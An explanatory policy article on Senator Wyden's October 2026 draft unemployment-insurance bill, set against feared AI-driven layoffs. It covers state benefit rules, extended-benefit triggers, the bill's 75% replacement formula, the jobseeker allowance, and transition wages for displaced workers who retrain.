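# How Congress is responding to feared AI layoffs: Wyden's October 2026 unemployment bill and the other proposals

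## How unemployment insurance works and how Congress changes it

The Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act is a draft U.S. Senate bill that would raise unemployment benefits, pay them for longer and offer them to more people. It would also add support for workers who lose their jobs to artificial intelligence (AI). Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, released it on October 23, 2026. His co-sponsors are Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, and Senators Michael Bennet and Elizabeth Warren, according to the committee's announcement, *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026).

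Members of Congress had already proposed several bills on AI and jobs, many of them about training, CBS News reported in *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). Some members want employers to report layoffs caused by AI. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, want better data first, and their bill would add questions about AI at work to federal surveys, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026). Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, would tax the AI industry to pay for training and a stronger safety net. *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, 2026) includes statements from unions and former officials endorsing his plan. Wyden has also drafted a tax on data center operators. Opponents see no case yet for new federal benefits. A writer at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative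 think tank, objects that nobody knows how many jobs AI has eliminated and that unemployment is historically low.

Most of Wyden's proposal consists of changes to unemployment insurance, a program that dates from 1935.

### A state program under federal conditions

Unemployment insurance pays weekly cash to people who lose jobs through no fault of their own. It consists of 53 programs, one for each state, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the U.S. Virgin Islands. Federal law sets broad conditions and the Labor Department oversees the programs, but each state decides who qualifies, how much they get and for how many weeks. The program is meant to temporarily replace part of a worker's lost wages and to steady the economy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Fundamentals of Unemployment Compensation* (2026). In good years the program's taxes bring in more than the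 benefits cost, and in a recession the surplus is paid out to people who will spend it.

Employers pay for unemployment insurance through two payroll taxes. The federal tax is 0.6% of the first $7,000 that each employee earns in a year, or at most $42 a worker. It covers administration, loans to states whose funds run out, and half the cost of extended benefits, the extra weeks of support available when a state's unemployment is high. State payroll taxes pay for regular benefits, the first weeks of support. In fiscal year 2025, state taxes raised an estimated $43.7 billion, compared with $7.2 billion from the federal tax.

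A state must tax at least the first $7,000 of each worker's pay. California and Florida tax no more than that, while Washington taxes the first $78,200. Federal law also ties each employer's state tax rate to the benefits its former employees have drawn, which is called experience rating. An employer therefore saves money when a former employee does not collect benefits, unless it already pays the state's maximum rate. A state whose fund runs out of money must still pay benefits, so it borrows from the federal government. By the end of September 2020, 19 jurisdictions owed a total of $34.1 billion, the Congressional Research Service reports in *Unemployment Insurance* (2026). If a state has not repaid after about two years, the federal tax on its employers can rise.

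To collect unemployment benefits, a person must have lost their job through no fault of their own and must be able to work, available for work, and looking for it. They must also have earned enough during the base period, which is usually the first four of the last five completed calendar quarters and so leaves out their most recent pay. The minimum varies widely by state. A worker can qualify in California with $1,300 in their highest-paid quarter, while one of Michigan's two tests requires $5,328, and Washington requires 680 hours of work instead of a set amount of pay, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Significant Provisions of State Unemployment Insurance Laws* (2026).

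Unemployment insurance excludes people with no recent earnings, and usually those who quit without good cause or were fired for misconduct. The largest excluded group is the self-employed, which can include independent contractors and gig workers.

### What claimants get

Most states set the weekly benefit amount, the payment for a full week without work, at about half of former weekly pay, up to a cap. The cap accounts for most of the difference between states. For someone who earned a steady $1,000 a week, or $13,000 a quarter, the formulas in Mississippi, Florida and Washington all give about $500. Mississippi and Florida divide the best quarter's earnings by 26, and Washington takes 3.85% of the average of the two best quarters. Washington pays the full amount because its cap is $1,152, but Mississippi pays at most $235 and Florida at most $275. The cap starts to reduce benefits at earnings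 of about $24,000 a year in Mississippi and about $120,000 in Washington.

States also differ in how many weeks they pay benefits. Most pay for up to 26 weeks, but 16 have lower limits, and Arkansas, Florida, Louisiana, North Carolina and Tennessee now stop at 12, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities paper *How Many Weeks of Unemployment Compensation Are Available?* Eleven of the 16 adjust their limits as conditions in the state change. Many claimants in the 26-week states also get fewer weeks, because the law there ties the number of weeks to past earnings. Until 2009 every state offered at least 26 weeks. Ten cut back after the recession of 2007–2009, and Kentucky, Iowa and Oklahoma did so after the pandemic, the Center found.

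Multiplying the cap by the weeks gives the most that a claimant without dependents can draw in regular benefits:

| State | Maximum weekly benefit | Maximum weeks | Most a claimant can draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | $275 | 12 | $3,300 |
| Tennessee | $325 | 12 | $3,900 |
| Mississippi | $235 | 26 | $6,110 |
| California | $450 | 26 | $11,700 |
| Texas | $605 | 26 | $15,730 |
| New York | $869 | 26 | $22,594 |
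| Washington | $1,152 | 26 | $29,952 |
| Massachusetts | $1,105 | 30 | $33,150 |

The average payment nationwide was $492 a week in the 12 months to July 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Labor. Claimants drew benefits for just under 16 weeks on average, and about 36% used up their regular benefits.

The replacement rate, the weekly benefit as a share of former weekly pay, averages less than 40%, according to the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that favors more generous benefits. The average is below 40% largely because of the caps, even when the formula is set to replace half of pay. State figures are older, but they show how low the rate can go. In 2019 the average claimant in Alaska received $255 a week, or 27% of the usual weekly pay of $931, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *UI replacement rates* (2021).

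All of these averages leave out the people who get nothing, and they are the majority. At the end of February 2026 about 1.85 million people were on state benefits, while 7.57 million were unemployed that month. Those counts come from the National Employment Law Project (2026), a worker advocacy group that has endorsed Wyden's bill. They put the recipiency rate, the share of unemployed people who receive unemployment insurance, at roughly 24%. (The group's campaign page, *Expand Unemployment Insurance for People Out of Work*, has one in three, with no date attached; the February counts are the better guide.)

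The rate is low partly because most unemployed people do not apply for benefits. In 2022 nearly 75% did not, Fortune (2026) reported from Bureau of Labor Statistics data, and experts told the magazine that the figure still holds. The unemployed also include people who quit, people looking for a first job and people whose benefits have run out. A low rate therefore does not mean that states reject three in four claims.

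State rules and procedures also affect how many unemployed people receive benefits, though it is hard to say how much. In 2022 the recipiency rate was below 15% in 12 states and above 30% in 10, according to the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Benefit Adequacy and Recipiency Report* (2023). The National Employment Law Project's state table shows that the unemployment rate rose by 0.9 percentage points in both Oregon and Florida between December 2024 and December 2025. Over about the same year, the number of people on benefits rose by 17.9% in Oregon but fell by 12.8% in Florida, even though the program is meant to expand when people lose jobs. The two states have different industries, and the type of layoff also matters (federal job cuts pushed claims up sharply in Virginia), so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of state rules.

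### How extended benefits switch on

Congress added extended benefits in 1970 so that benefits would automatically last longer in a bad economy. The extra weeks begin when unemployment reaches a set rate, called a trigger. Current law has several triggers, based on two measures of unemployment. The total unemployment rate is the familiar one, the share of the labor force that is out of work and looking for a job. The insured unemployment rate counts only people claiming benefits, as a share of the workers the program covers. States calculate both as 13-week or three-month averages.

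| Trigger | Where it applies | Comparison with earlier years | Extra weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insured rate of 5% | Every state | At least 120% of the average for the same weeks in the two previous years | Up to 13 |
| Insured rate of 6% | States that opt in | None | Up to 13 |
| Total rate of 6.5% | States that opt in | At least 110% of the rate for the same period in either of the two previous years | Up to 13 |
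| Total rate of 8% | States that opt in | Same as for 6.5% | Up to 20 |

The extra weeks pay the same weekly amount as regular benefits, and the federal government and the state split the cost evenly. Claimants must meet stricter rules, including having worked full-time for at least 20 weeks in the base period and accepting any job within their capabilities.

No state has paid extended benefits since April 2022, and none is close to triggering them. The national insured unemployment rate was 1.2% at the start of August 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Weekly Claims* (2026), and would have to more than quadruple to reach the trigger that applies in every state. The rate is low partly because only a small share of jobless people collect benefits. When few of a state's jobless people collect them, its insured rate stays low even if many people are out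 of work, so this trigger is least sensitive in the states where regular benefits are hardest to get.

Extra benefits can also start too late. A 13-week average takes time to rise, and people whose regular benefits have run out go without in the meantime, according to the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Unemployment Insurance in a Crisis* (2025). The comparison with earlier years can also switch off the required trigger while unemployment is still high. If a state's insured rate stays at 5.5% for three years, the third year's rate is no higher than in the previous two, so it fails the 120% test. The extra weeks of benefits then end at once for everyone, including people partway through them.

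When a state cuts the number of weeks it pays regular benefits, the extension shrinks too. The basic extension is 13 weeks or half the state's regular maximum, whichever is smaller. A worker can therefore receive up to 39 weeks of benefits in a state with a 26-week maximum, but only 18 in Arkansas, where the maximum is 12.

### Why Congress passed emergency programs in 2008 and 2020

Congress has never relied on the automatic system alone in a serious recession. It has created temporary extra benefits nine times, starting in 1958. Seven of those came after it set up extended benefits in 1970: in 1971, 1974, 1982, 1991, 2002, 2008 and 2020.

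The 2008 program, Emergency Unemployment Compensation, mainly extended how long people could collect benefits. It lasted until the end of 2013, and in September of that year it still offered up to 47 weeks beyond the regular 26, according to *Unemployment Insurance* (Whittaker and Isaacs, 2013). Extended benefits could have added at most 20 weeks, and only in states that had opted into the more generous trigger. The federal government also paid for the emergency weeks, so states with collapsing tax revenue did not have to cover half the cost.

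That half share affects whether states adopt the more sensitive total-rate triggers. When the federal government temporarily paid for extended benefits in full in 2020 and 2021, 13 states responded by adopting these triggers, but all 13 wrote the change to expire along with the federal money.

In 2020 length was the smaller problem. New claims jumped from 211,000 a week to 6.6 million, when the previous record, from October 1982, was 695,000, the National Employment Law Project recounts in *AI Is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026). Extended benefits start only after regular ones run out, do nothing to raise the weekly payment, and go only to people who qualified in the first place. The pandemic relief law of March 27, 2020 (the CARES Act) dealt with each of these separately:

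- Federal Pandemic Unemployment Compensation added $600 to every weekly payment, and later $300. It cost $443.6 billion.
- Pandemic Unemployment Assistance paid people whom the regular program excludes, such as gig workers and the self-employed, and cost $131.8 billion.
- Pandemic Emergency Unemployment Compensation gave more weeks to people who had used up their benefits, for $85.3 billion.

That totals about $661 billion, roughly 17 times what states paid in regular benefits in fiscal 2025. But emergency programs last only as long as Congress keeps agreeing to them. The $600 supplement ran out in late July 2020, and lawmakers took five months to agree on the $300 version. In between, President Trump used disaster-relief powers to fund a partial substitute for six weeks. All the pandemic benefits ended in September 2021.

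### How a bill gets through Congress

Making any of this permanent takes an ordinary law. The House and Senate must pass the same text, and the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto. After a member introduces a bill, it goes to the committee that handles its subject, which for unemployment insurance in the Senate is the Finance Committee. The majority party chairs the committee and largely controls which bills it takes up, and most bills never get out of committee. The Constitution also requires tax bills to begin in the House.

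The Finance Committee announced Wyden's bill as "draft legislation", and the text he released, the U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), has blanks where the bill number and the committee should be. Press accounts treated the bill as further along. Blake (2026) wrote in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* that Senate Democrats had introduced it.

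A bill needs only a simple majority to pass the Senate, but debate can usually continue until 60 of the 100 senators agree to end it. In practice, most contested bills therefore need 60 votes.

Budget reconciliation is the main way around the Senate's 60-vote threshold. Both chambers first adopt a budget resolution telling particular committees to change spending or taxes by set amounts. Senate debate on the resulting bill is limited to 20 hours, after which a simple majority can pass it. However, the Byrd rule restricts what the bill can contain. Any senator can object to a provision that does not change federal spending or revenue, or whose budget effect is merely incidental to some other aim. If the objection is upheld, the provision needs 60 votes to stay in. Senators can also object to provisions that would increase deficits beyond the years the resolution covers.

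Unemployment insurance fits this procedure even though states run the program. The federal budget treats even state-financed benefits as mandatory spending, so a rule that made states pay for more weeks would count as a change in federal outlays. Congress last extended the pandemic benefits through a reconciliation law, in March 2021. The reconciliation law of July 2025 barred people who had earned more than $1 million in the previous year from receiving certain federal unemployment benefits. In September 2021, Wyden, who then chaired the Finance Committee, wanted to put a 26-week minimum for every state into the Democrats' $3.5 trillion budget package, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Wyden Aims to Use Budget Bill to Mandate 26 Weeks* (2021). The minimum never became law.

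A Congress lasts two years, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by the end lapses. The current Congress, the 119th, ends on January 3, 2027, ten weeks after Wyden released his draft. Sponsors can reintroduce a lapsed bill, but it gets a new number and starts from the beginning. Wyden, Bennet and Representative Don Beyer introduced Wyden's previous overhaul of unemployment insurance in October 2023, and it lapsed with that Congress. Wyden reintroduced it in July 2025 as the *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* (2025), which went to the Finance Committee. The new bill builds on the 2025 version.

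## Wyden's bill: higher, longer and wider unemployment benefits

The Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act was still a draft on October 23, but CBS News and Blake both reported it as an introduced bill. The mix-up may come from the draft's first page, which includes the wording that Wyden and his co-sponsors "introduced the following bill; which was read twice." Senate bills routinely open with those words, which drafters add before the bill is introduced. Blake does call the proposals draft legislation at the end of his article.

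Fewer senators have signed on to the draft than to the 2025 Wyden bill it is based on. Bennet, Warren, Jack Reed, Bernie Sanders, John Fetterman and Cory Booker co-sponsored the 2025 bill, according to the U.S. Senate text, but only Bennet and Warren are also on the new draft. Schumer, who did not co-sponsor the 2025 bill when Wyden introduced it, has joined them.

### The case for the bill

Three groups have endorsed the draft: the National Employment Law Project, the Economic Security Project, which campaigns for cash support to households, and Employ America, a research group focused on full employment.

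Supporters argue that people who lose their jobs should get help whatever the cause. *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, from the Economic Policy Institute, likewise calls for reducing the harm of losing a job "for any reason," though the institute is not among the bill's endorsers.

Suppose a company buys AI software for its payroll department, loses a big customer in the same quarter, and lays off four of its ten clerks. Outsiders can't tell which of the four lost their jobs to the software, and the company may not know either. All four still have rent to pay. A program for AI layoffs would have to decide which of them qualify, and both the employer and the clerks might have reasons to slant their accounts. Unemployment insurance only requires that the clerks didn't quit or get fired for misconduct.

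Congress does not need to know how many jobs AI has eliminated to run a program that pays anyone who is laid off, which answers part of the objection that nobody knows the number. But supporters have to defend higher benefits for unemployed workers in general, in good years as well as bad. Unless AI layoffs become very common, most of the money will go to people who lost their jobs for other reasons.

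Supporters also want the changes in place before they are needed, or, in Wyden's words, "before the next economic crisis." Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues that uncertainty about the pace and size of AI job losses is no excuse for failing to help workers now. During the pandemic, Congress let the $600 supplement lapse before it agreed on a replacement, which supports the case for acting early. The draft gives states until January 1, 2028, to change their laws. If Congress waited for unemployment to jump and then gave states as much time, many people who lost jobs early would use up their benefits before the new rules took effect. The 2028 deadline also means the bill guarantees little to anyone laid off in 2027.

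One part of the bill does depend on why a job disappeared: the transition wages for displaced workers who retrain.

### What Wyden added to the 2025 bill

Most of the bill predates the current worry about AI. Wyden released a draft overhaul of unemployment insurance in 2021, the year he also tried to put a 26-week minimum into the Democrats' budget package. The case for reform rested on the pandemic then, and still did in 2025. Congress's emergency programs kept people housed but "did nothing to fix the underlying problems," according to the Office of Senator Michael Bennet's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (2025), which does not mention AI. In a statement from his office, Bennet complained of a "patchwork of outdated state systems."

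Apart from its short title, the October draft has 33 sections, and 29 of them have the same headings as sections of the 2025 bill. The four additions are:

- transition wages for workers who retrain;
- a pilot program of scholarships for them;
- a section on suitable work, the test that decides which job offers a claimant can turn down without losing benefits;
- a change to how the earned income credit, a tax credit for low-paid workers, treats unemployment benefits.

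Wyden also delayed the start date by a year, from January 2027 to January 2028, and put the changes to regular benefits ahead of those to extended benefits.

The October bill's rules on minimum weeks, benefit formulas, caps and part-time work repeat the 2025 bill almost word for word, apart from the date. The 2025 bill is therefore a good guide to sections with matching headings, though Wyden may have changed some amounts. The details of extended benefits and the jobseeker allowance given here come from the 2025 bill.

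### Higher regular benefits for at least 26 weeks

The bill would set minimum standards for the states by adding to a list of conditions in the federal tax code. If a state's law doesn't meet those conditions, its employers lose a credit that normally cuts the federal unemployment tax from 6% to 0.6%. They would then pay $420 a year for each worker instead of $42, so states have a strong reason to comply.

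Three of the new conditions, in the U.S. Senate draft text, would set how much a laid-off worker gets:

- Benefits must last at least 26 weeks.
- The weekly benefit amount must be at least 75% of earnings in the worker's best quarter of the base period, divided by 13, unless that exceeds the state's maximum.
- The state's maximum must be at least two-thirds of its average weekly wage. The Labor Department would set the wage figure as of each October 1, and it would apply to claims from the following January.

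The first condition overrides the lower limits in 16 states and also bars the formulas that give many claimants in the other states fewer than 26 weeks.

Under the other two conditions, high earners can get a smaller share of their former pay than other workers. In a state where the average weekly wage is $1,200, the lowest permissible cap is $800. A worker who earned a steady $1,000 a week made $13,000 in their best quarter. Three-quarters of that is $9,750, which divided by 13 weeks gives a benefit of $750 a week. Someone who earned $2,000 a week would get $1,500 by the same formula, but the cap cuts it to $800, or 40% of former pay.

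| Former weekly pay | 75% of pay | Weekly benefit | Replacement rate | Total over 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $600 | $450 | $450 | 75% | $11,700 |
| $1,000 | $750 | $750 | 75% | $19,500 |
| $1,200 | $900 | $800 | 67% | $20,800 |
| $2,000 | $1,500 | $800 | 40% | $20,800 |
| $3,000 | $2,250 | $800 | 27% | $20,800 |

So the bill guarantees the full 75% only to workers who earn up to eight-ninths of the average wage (two-thirds divided by three-quarters). In the example, that is $1,067 a week, or about $55,500 a year. Above that level, a state that sets its cap at the minimum would replace a smaller share of pay, falling to two-thirds for someone on exactly the average wage. AI-related job cuts have so far been concentrated in technology, Blake reports. Many people in that industry earn well above the average, so the cap matters more for them than the 75% formula.

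Even so, the increase over current law is large. Florida now pays the worker who earned $1,000 a week at most $3,300 in total, about a sixth of the $19,500 in the example. Washington would also have to change its law, despite its high cap, because its formula replaces only about half of pay.

Basing benefits on the best quarter helps people with uneven earnings, sometimes a lot. Suppose a seasonal worker makes $13,000 in the summer quarter and $6,500 in each of the other three. Their pay averages $625 a week over the year, but the formula gives them $750, or 120% of that average. The conditions do not limit benefits to a worker's average pay. The question of whether benefits this high would slow the search for work applies most to people like this.

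States would get no federal money to meet these conditions. They would still pay for regular benefits from their own payroll taxes, and states with the lowest benefits would need the largest increases. Florida, for example, would have to pay benefits for more than twice as many weeks, at a much higher rate, from a tax on the first $7,000 of each worker's pay. Wyden's separate draft tax on data centers would raise money for worker assistance.

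### Part-time work and recent earnings

A state could no longer refuse benefits solely because someone wants part-time work. The person would have to look for a job of at least 20 hours a week or half their usual hours, whichever is less. A parent who worked 30 hours a week before the layoff could look for a 15-hour-a-week job.

Under the draft, people who find part-time work could still claim benefits as long as they earn less than their weekly benefit amount. States would have to ignore earnings up to a third of that amount. For the worker with a $750 benefit, the state would ignore the first $250. If the worker earns $350 part-time, the remaining $100 comes off the benefit, leaving $650. The worker's total income is then $1,000, the same as before the layoff.

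The total stays at $1,000 over a wide range of earnings, assuming the state deducts every dollar above the first $250 and does no more than the bill requires:

| Part-time earnings | Benefit paid | Total income |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $750 | $750 |
| $250 | $750 | $1,000 |
| $350 | $650 | $1,000 |
| $700 | $300 | $1,000 |
| $750 | $0 | $750 |

This rewards taking a small job but not a bigger one. Between $250 and $750, each extra dollar of pay reduces the benefit by a dollar. At $750, the worker no longer qualifies for a partial benefit and loses the remaining $250 at once. A state could avoid this drop by letting people claim at higher earnings or by deducting less than a dollar for each dollar earned.

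The draft would also change which earnings count. The usual base period leaves out the most recently completed quarter. Someone who started a first job in July 2028 and lost it in October would have no earnings in the usual base period, July 2027 to June 2028. The bill would require states to count the most recently completed quarter, here July to September, either for everyone or for people who would not otherwise qualify. If someone falls short because of illness, injury, disability, or unpaid or reduced-pay leave to care for family, the state would have to look back at least four more quarters.

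All these rules would apply from January 1, 2028, or earlier in any state that changes its law sooner.

### Who else could collect regular benefits

The draft's remaining sections on regular benefits mostly widen eligibility. In the 2025 version, a worker qualifies by earning $1,000 in their best quarter and $1,500 over the whole base period. The change would be small in California but large in Michigan, where one current test requires more than five times as much in the best quarter.

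The 2025 bill would also protect people who quit for certain reasons:

- a family member's illness or disability;
- the loss of child care;
- a workplace that moves, including a spouse's;
- an unusual risk to health or safety;
- an employer that breaks state or federal law;
- harassment, domestic violence, sexual assault or stalking.

Other sections would cover more student workers and some workers in labor disputes, and would treat the end of a temporary assignment as a layoff. States would also have to pay benefits for the first week of unemployment, which some states now leave unpaid as a waiting week.

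For gig workers, the main change is who counts as an employee. The 2025 bill would make every state use the "ABC test" for unemployment insurance. Under that test, a worker is an employee unless the company can show that it does not control how the person works, that the work falls outside its usual business, and that the person has an independent trade. Companies that rely on contractors often have trouble with the second condition. A ride-hailing company, for instance, would have to argue that driving passengers is not its usual business. If it failed the test, it would pay unemployment taxes on its drivers, and they could collect regular benefits.

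The federal government would pay for two supplements. One is $25 a week for each dependent, so the worker on $750 a week would get $800 if they had two children. The other would raise the replacement rate to 100% during public health emergencies and other major disasters or emergencies. Unlike the flat $600 a week added in 2020, this supplement would depend on each person's pay. Workers laid off because of AI would presumably not qualify for it unless the government declared an emergency.

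The 2025 bill would also require every state to run two programs that only some offer now. Self-employment assistance supports unemployed people while they start a business. Short-time compensation pays part of the weekly benefit to workers whose employer cuts their hours instead of laying some of them off. The bill would allow cuts in hours of up to 80%.

### Longer benefits when unemployment rises

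The 2025 bill would lower the total-rate trigger for extended benefits from 6.5% to 5.5% and apply it in every state, including those that have not opted in. According to the Office of Senator Michael Bennet, 13 extra weeks would become available when any one of these conditions is met:

- The state's total unemployment rate averages at least 5.5% over three months.
- The national rate averages at least 5.5% over three months. This switches on extended benefits in every state.
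- The national three-month average is at least half a percentage point above its lowest level of the previous 12 months. This also covers every state.
- The state's insured unemployment rate is at least 5%.

The third condition resembles the Sahm rule, a recession signal named after the economist Claudia Sahm. It responds to a rise in unemployment even when the level is low. If the national average went from 4.3% to 4.8% within a year, every state would start paying extra weeks. They would stop under this condition only once the average had fallen for two months in a row, was below 5.5%, and was less than 1.5 points above its level when the trigger switched on.

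The bill would also drop the comparison with earlier years from the insured-rate trigger and count more people in the insured rate, including those already on extended benefits.

A sudden recession would trip these triggers early, but slow job losses from AI might not. If unemployment rose by 0.4 points a year from 4.3%, it would never meet the half-point test and would take three years to reach 5.5%. Half a point of the labor force is roughly 850,000 people, so even severe job losses in one occupation might not trip the national triggers.

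When unemployment rises further, the number of extra weeks grows:

| Total unemployment rate | Extended benefits under the 2025 bill | Total with 26 regular weeks | Most available under current law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5% to under 6.5% | 13 weeks | 39 weeks | 26 weeks |
| 6.5% to under 7.5% | 26 weeks | 52 weeks | 39 weeks |
| 7.5% to under 8.5% | 39 weeks | 65 weeks | 39 weeks, or 46 from 8% |
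| 8.5% or more | 52 weeks | 78 weeks | 46 weeks |

The last column applies to a state that offers 26 weeks of regular benefits, has opted into the triggers based on the total unemployment rate, and passes the comparison with earlier years. It leaves out the trigger based on the insured unemployment rate, which can switch on extended benefits at a lower total unemployment rate.

The table also shows that the 52 weeks in the 2025 bill come on top of the regular 26, for a total of 78. Press accounts have made 52 weeks sound like the total. CBS News wrote that the bill would "double" benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps, and Blake compared 52 weeks at 8.5% unemployment with today's standard of up to 26.

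Under the U.S. Senate text of that bill, claimants could receive up to 52 weeks of extended benefits on top of their regular ones at 8.5% unemployment, compared with 13 under current law. The bill also removes a limit on regular and extended benefits combined, which would otherwise have kept the total at 39 weeks. The summary from Bennet's office also lists 52 weeks of extended benefits.

It is fairly safe to infer that the October draft works the same way, because its section on this point has the same heading and the figures in the press exactly match the top tier of the 2025 bill. A total of 52 weeks would also be only six more than current law can provide at that unemployment rate.

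The total could be higher still in a fast-moving recession. The 2025 text doubles the basic 13 weeks to 26 when the half-point trigger and one of the 5.5% triggers are both on, and adds the extra 13 weeks to any from the higher tiers. Read literally, the text provides 65 weeks of extended benefits, and 91 weeks in all, when unemployment is 8.5% and the half-point trigger is on. The summary from Bennet's office omits this.

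The federal government would pay the full cost of extended benefits, except those based on jobs at state and local governments and nonprofit organizations, for which it would pay half under the 2025 text. States could not charge extended benefits to a former employer's tax record. Full funding would remove the cost that has kept states from adopting the more sensitive triggers, and the bill would no longer let states choose whether to use them. It would also exempt extended benefits from automatic federal budget cuts.

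Several smaller changes would make the extra weeks more dependable:

- People would keep the weeks already credited to them when unemployment falls to a lower tier. If extended benefits switch off entirely, they could go on drawing what remains for up to six months.
- The basic extension would be 13 weeks or half of regular benefits, whichever is greater instead of whichever is smaller.
- Claimants would no longer need 20 weeks of full-time work in the base period, though they would still have to take any job within their capabilities.
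- A person whose benefit year ends while extended weeks remain could keep drawing at the old rate, if a new claim would pay at least $25 a week less. Without this, a few months of low-paid work could leave someone with a smaller benefit than if they had not worked.

### A jobseeker allowance for people outside the system

Even with these changes, unemployment insurance would leave out people with no recent job, so the jobseeker allowance is for them. The Senate Finance Committee says the allowance is meant to ensure that "no one falls through the cracks, including gig workers."

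In the 2025 bill the allowance was $250 a week, rising each year with inflation, and the October amount may differ. It normally lasted 26 weeks, for a total of $6,500, and longer when unemployment was high. The federal government paid the full cost. To qualify, a person had to:

- be unemployed or partly unemployed;
- be able to work, available for work and actively looking for it;
- have no right to regular benefits, or a right to less than $250 a week;
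- be at least 19, or 18 if they had been in foster care, or have finished high school;
- have an adjusted gross income below the cap on earnings subject to Social Security tax, which is $184,500 in 2026.

People looking for less than 20 hours of work a week could get at most half.

A new graduate looking for a first job would qualify, and so would a freelance illustrator whose clients have switched to AI. The list has no condition on how the last job ended, so the allowance could also cover people who quit without good cause, whom unemployment insurance usually excludes. Paying people who have no record of covered work is a larger break with current policy than the higher benefits, because unemployment insurance has always required such a record.

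The allowance would also top up small unemployment benefits. The 2025 bill subtracts any regular benefit from the $250, so a worker entitled to $150 would get another $100. Under the 75% formula, this would help anyone who earned less than about $333 a week in their best quarter. Someone who earned $200 a week would receive $250 in total, more than they had earned.

For most self-employed people, though, $250 is far less than an employee would get. A driver who averages $800 a week after expenses would receive 31% of that, while an employee on the same pay would get 75%, or $600. The 2025 bill closes this gap when unemployment is above 7.5%. People with documented self-employment could then claim a supplement that brings their allowance to roughly 75% of their average earnings in the last completed tax year. At lower unemployment, the driver would get much more if the ABC test classified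 them as an employee.

The allowance could be expensive because many unemployed people are not on state benefits, about 5.7 million of 7.57 million in February 2026. If all of them drew a weekly $250, it would cost around $1.4 billion a week. State payroll taxes for regular benefits raised about $840 million a week in fiscal 2025. The actual cost would probably be lower, since many people would not apply and others would reach the 26-week limit. But the new payment might also add to the cost by leading some people outside the labor force to start looking for work.

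### The earned income credit

The last part of the bill, headed "Tax Fairness for Displaced Workers," changes how the earned income credit treats unemployment benefits. The 2025 bill had no similar provision. The credit grows with a worker's earnings up to a point, levels off, and then shrinks as income rises. Families whose credit is larger than the income tax they owe get the difference as a refund.

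Under current law, unemployment benefits count as income but not as earnings, so they can reduce the credit but never increase it. A low-paid worker who is laid off can therefore lose wages and part of the credit in the same year. The part's title suggests Wyden would count at least some benefits as earnings, though he could also stop them from reducing the credit.

For a parent with one child, the credit starts at 34 cents for each dollar earned. If that parent earns $6,000 before a layoff and then draws $6,000 in benefits, the credit under current law is $2,040. If the benefits counted in full as earnings, it would be $4,080.

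## Income and tuition for workers who retrain

The transition wages in Wyden's bill have a different rationale from its other provisions. Unemployment insurance gives a laid-off worker time to find a similar job. But if AI has taken over the work, few employers may still offer similar jobs, and a larger check would only pay for a longer search. On this view, the worker needs a new occupation and enough income to live on while learning it. The finance expert Michael Ryan told Blake that finding another job and rebuilding a career are "two very different problems."

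Losing a long-held job can reduce a worker's pay for far longer than any unemployment benefit lasts. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993) that long-serving Pennsylvania workers who lost jobs at shrinking firms had long-term losses averaging about 25% of their earnings. Some of that was probably due to losing seniority, or skills useful only to the old employer, which a course won't necessarily restore.

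Workers who move up usually do so by taking better-paid jobs that use similar skills, rather than starting over in an unrelated field. Justin Heck of Opportunity@Work, a group that promotes hiring people without bachelor's degrees, described this pattern in his Senate testimony, citing an analysis of 130 million job changes over ten years. Workers often moved up through what Heck calls "gateway" jobs, which lead from low-wage work to stable, higher-paid work.

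That suggests retraining works best when it builds on what someone already knows. But AI may also threaten other jobs that use the same skills. A payroll clerk's skills suit billing and bookkeeping, but software that can do payroll can probably do much of that work too. Ken Clark, who runs the workforce organization EmployIndy, testified that the greatest long-term risk is disrupted career pathways rather than widespread unemployment, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Aims to Map AI’s Impact on US Workforce*.

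### Transition wages

Federal law already lets people study while they collect unemployment benefits if the state agency approves the course, but approval does not generally extend the benefits. In Florida they stop after 12 weeks, so someone who starts a nine-month course on the day of the layoff has no benefits for the last six months. Transition wages would provide an income during those months.

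The Senate Finance Committee describes the program as help for workers "displaced by AI disruption" who pursue education and retraining for higher-paying jobs. Blake describes a wider group, people who lose their jobs to technological change. A warehouse worker replaced by an ordinary sorting machine would fit Blake's description but not the committee's.

The committee's announcement does not define displacement, name an agency to decide who qualifies, or give a weekly amount for transition wages. If they matched the bill's minimum for regular benefits, a worker who used to earn $1,000 a week would get $750, three times the jobseeker allowance in the 2025 bill.

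Reports also differ on how long the payments would last. Blake gives up to 26 additional weeks but also cites a Roll Call report of income support lasting up to two years. Both figures could be right if the first covers only transition wages and the second covers everything a worker could draw. At 8.5% unemployment, 26 weeks of regular benefits, 52 weeks of extended benefits and 26 weeks of transition wages add up to 104 weeks, or two years.

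This is a guess based on the arithmetic. A trainee might instead be able to renew the payments every 26 weeks, for up to two years.

If the guess is right, two years of support would be available only in a deep recession. Extended benefits are currently off, so the total would be 52 weeks. That is long enough for a certificate course but not a two-year associate degree, and many people would spend some of those weeks looking for work before deciding to retrain.

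### The scholarship pilot

Transition wages would pay for rent and food. The draft would help with tuition through a separate "transition scholarship pilot program" for workers enrolled in job training, according to the Roll Call report that Blake cites. A pilot normally covers a limited number of people for a limited time, so drawing transition wages would not guarantee a worker help with tuition.

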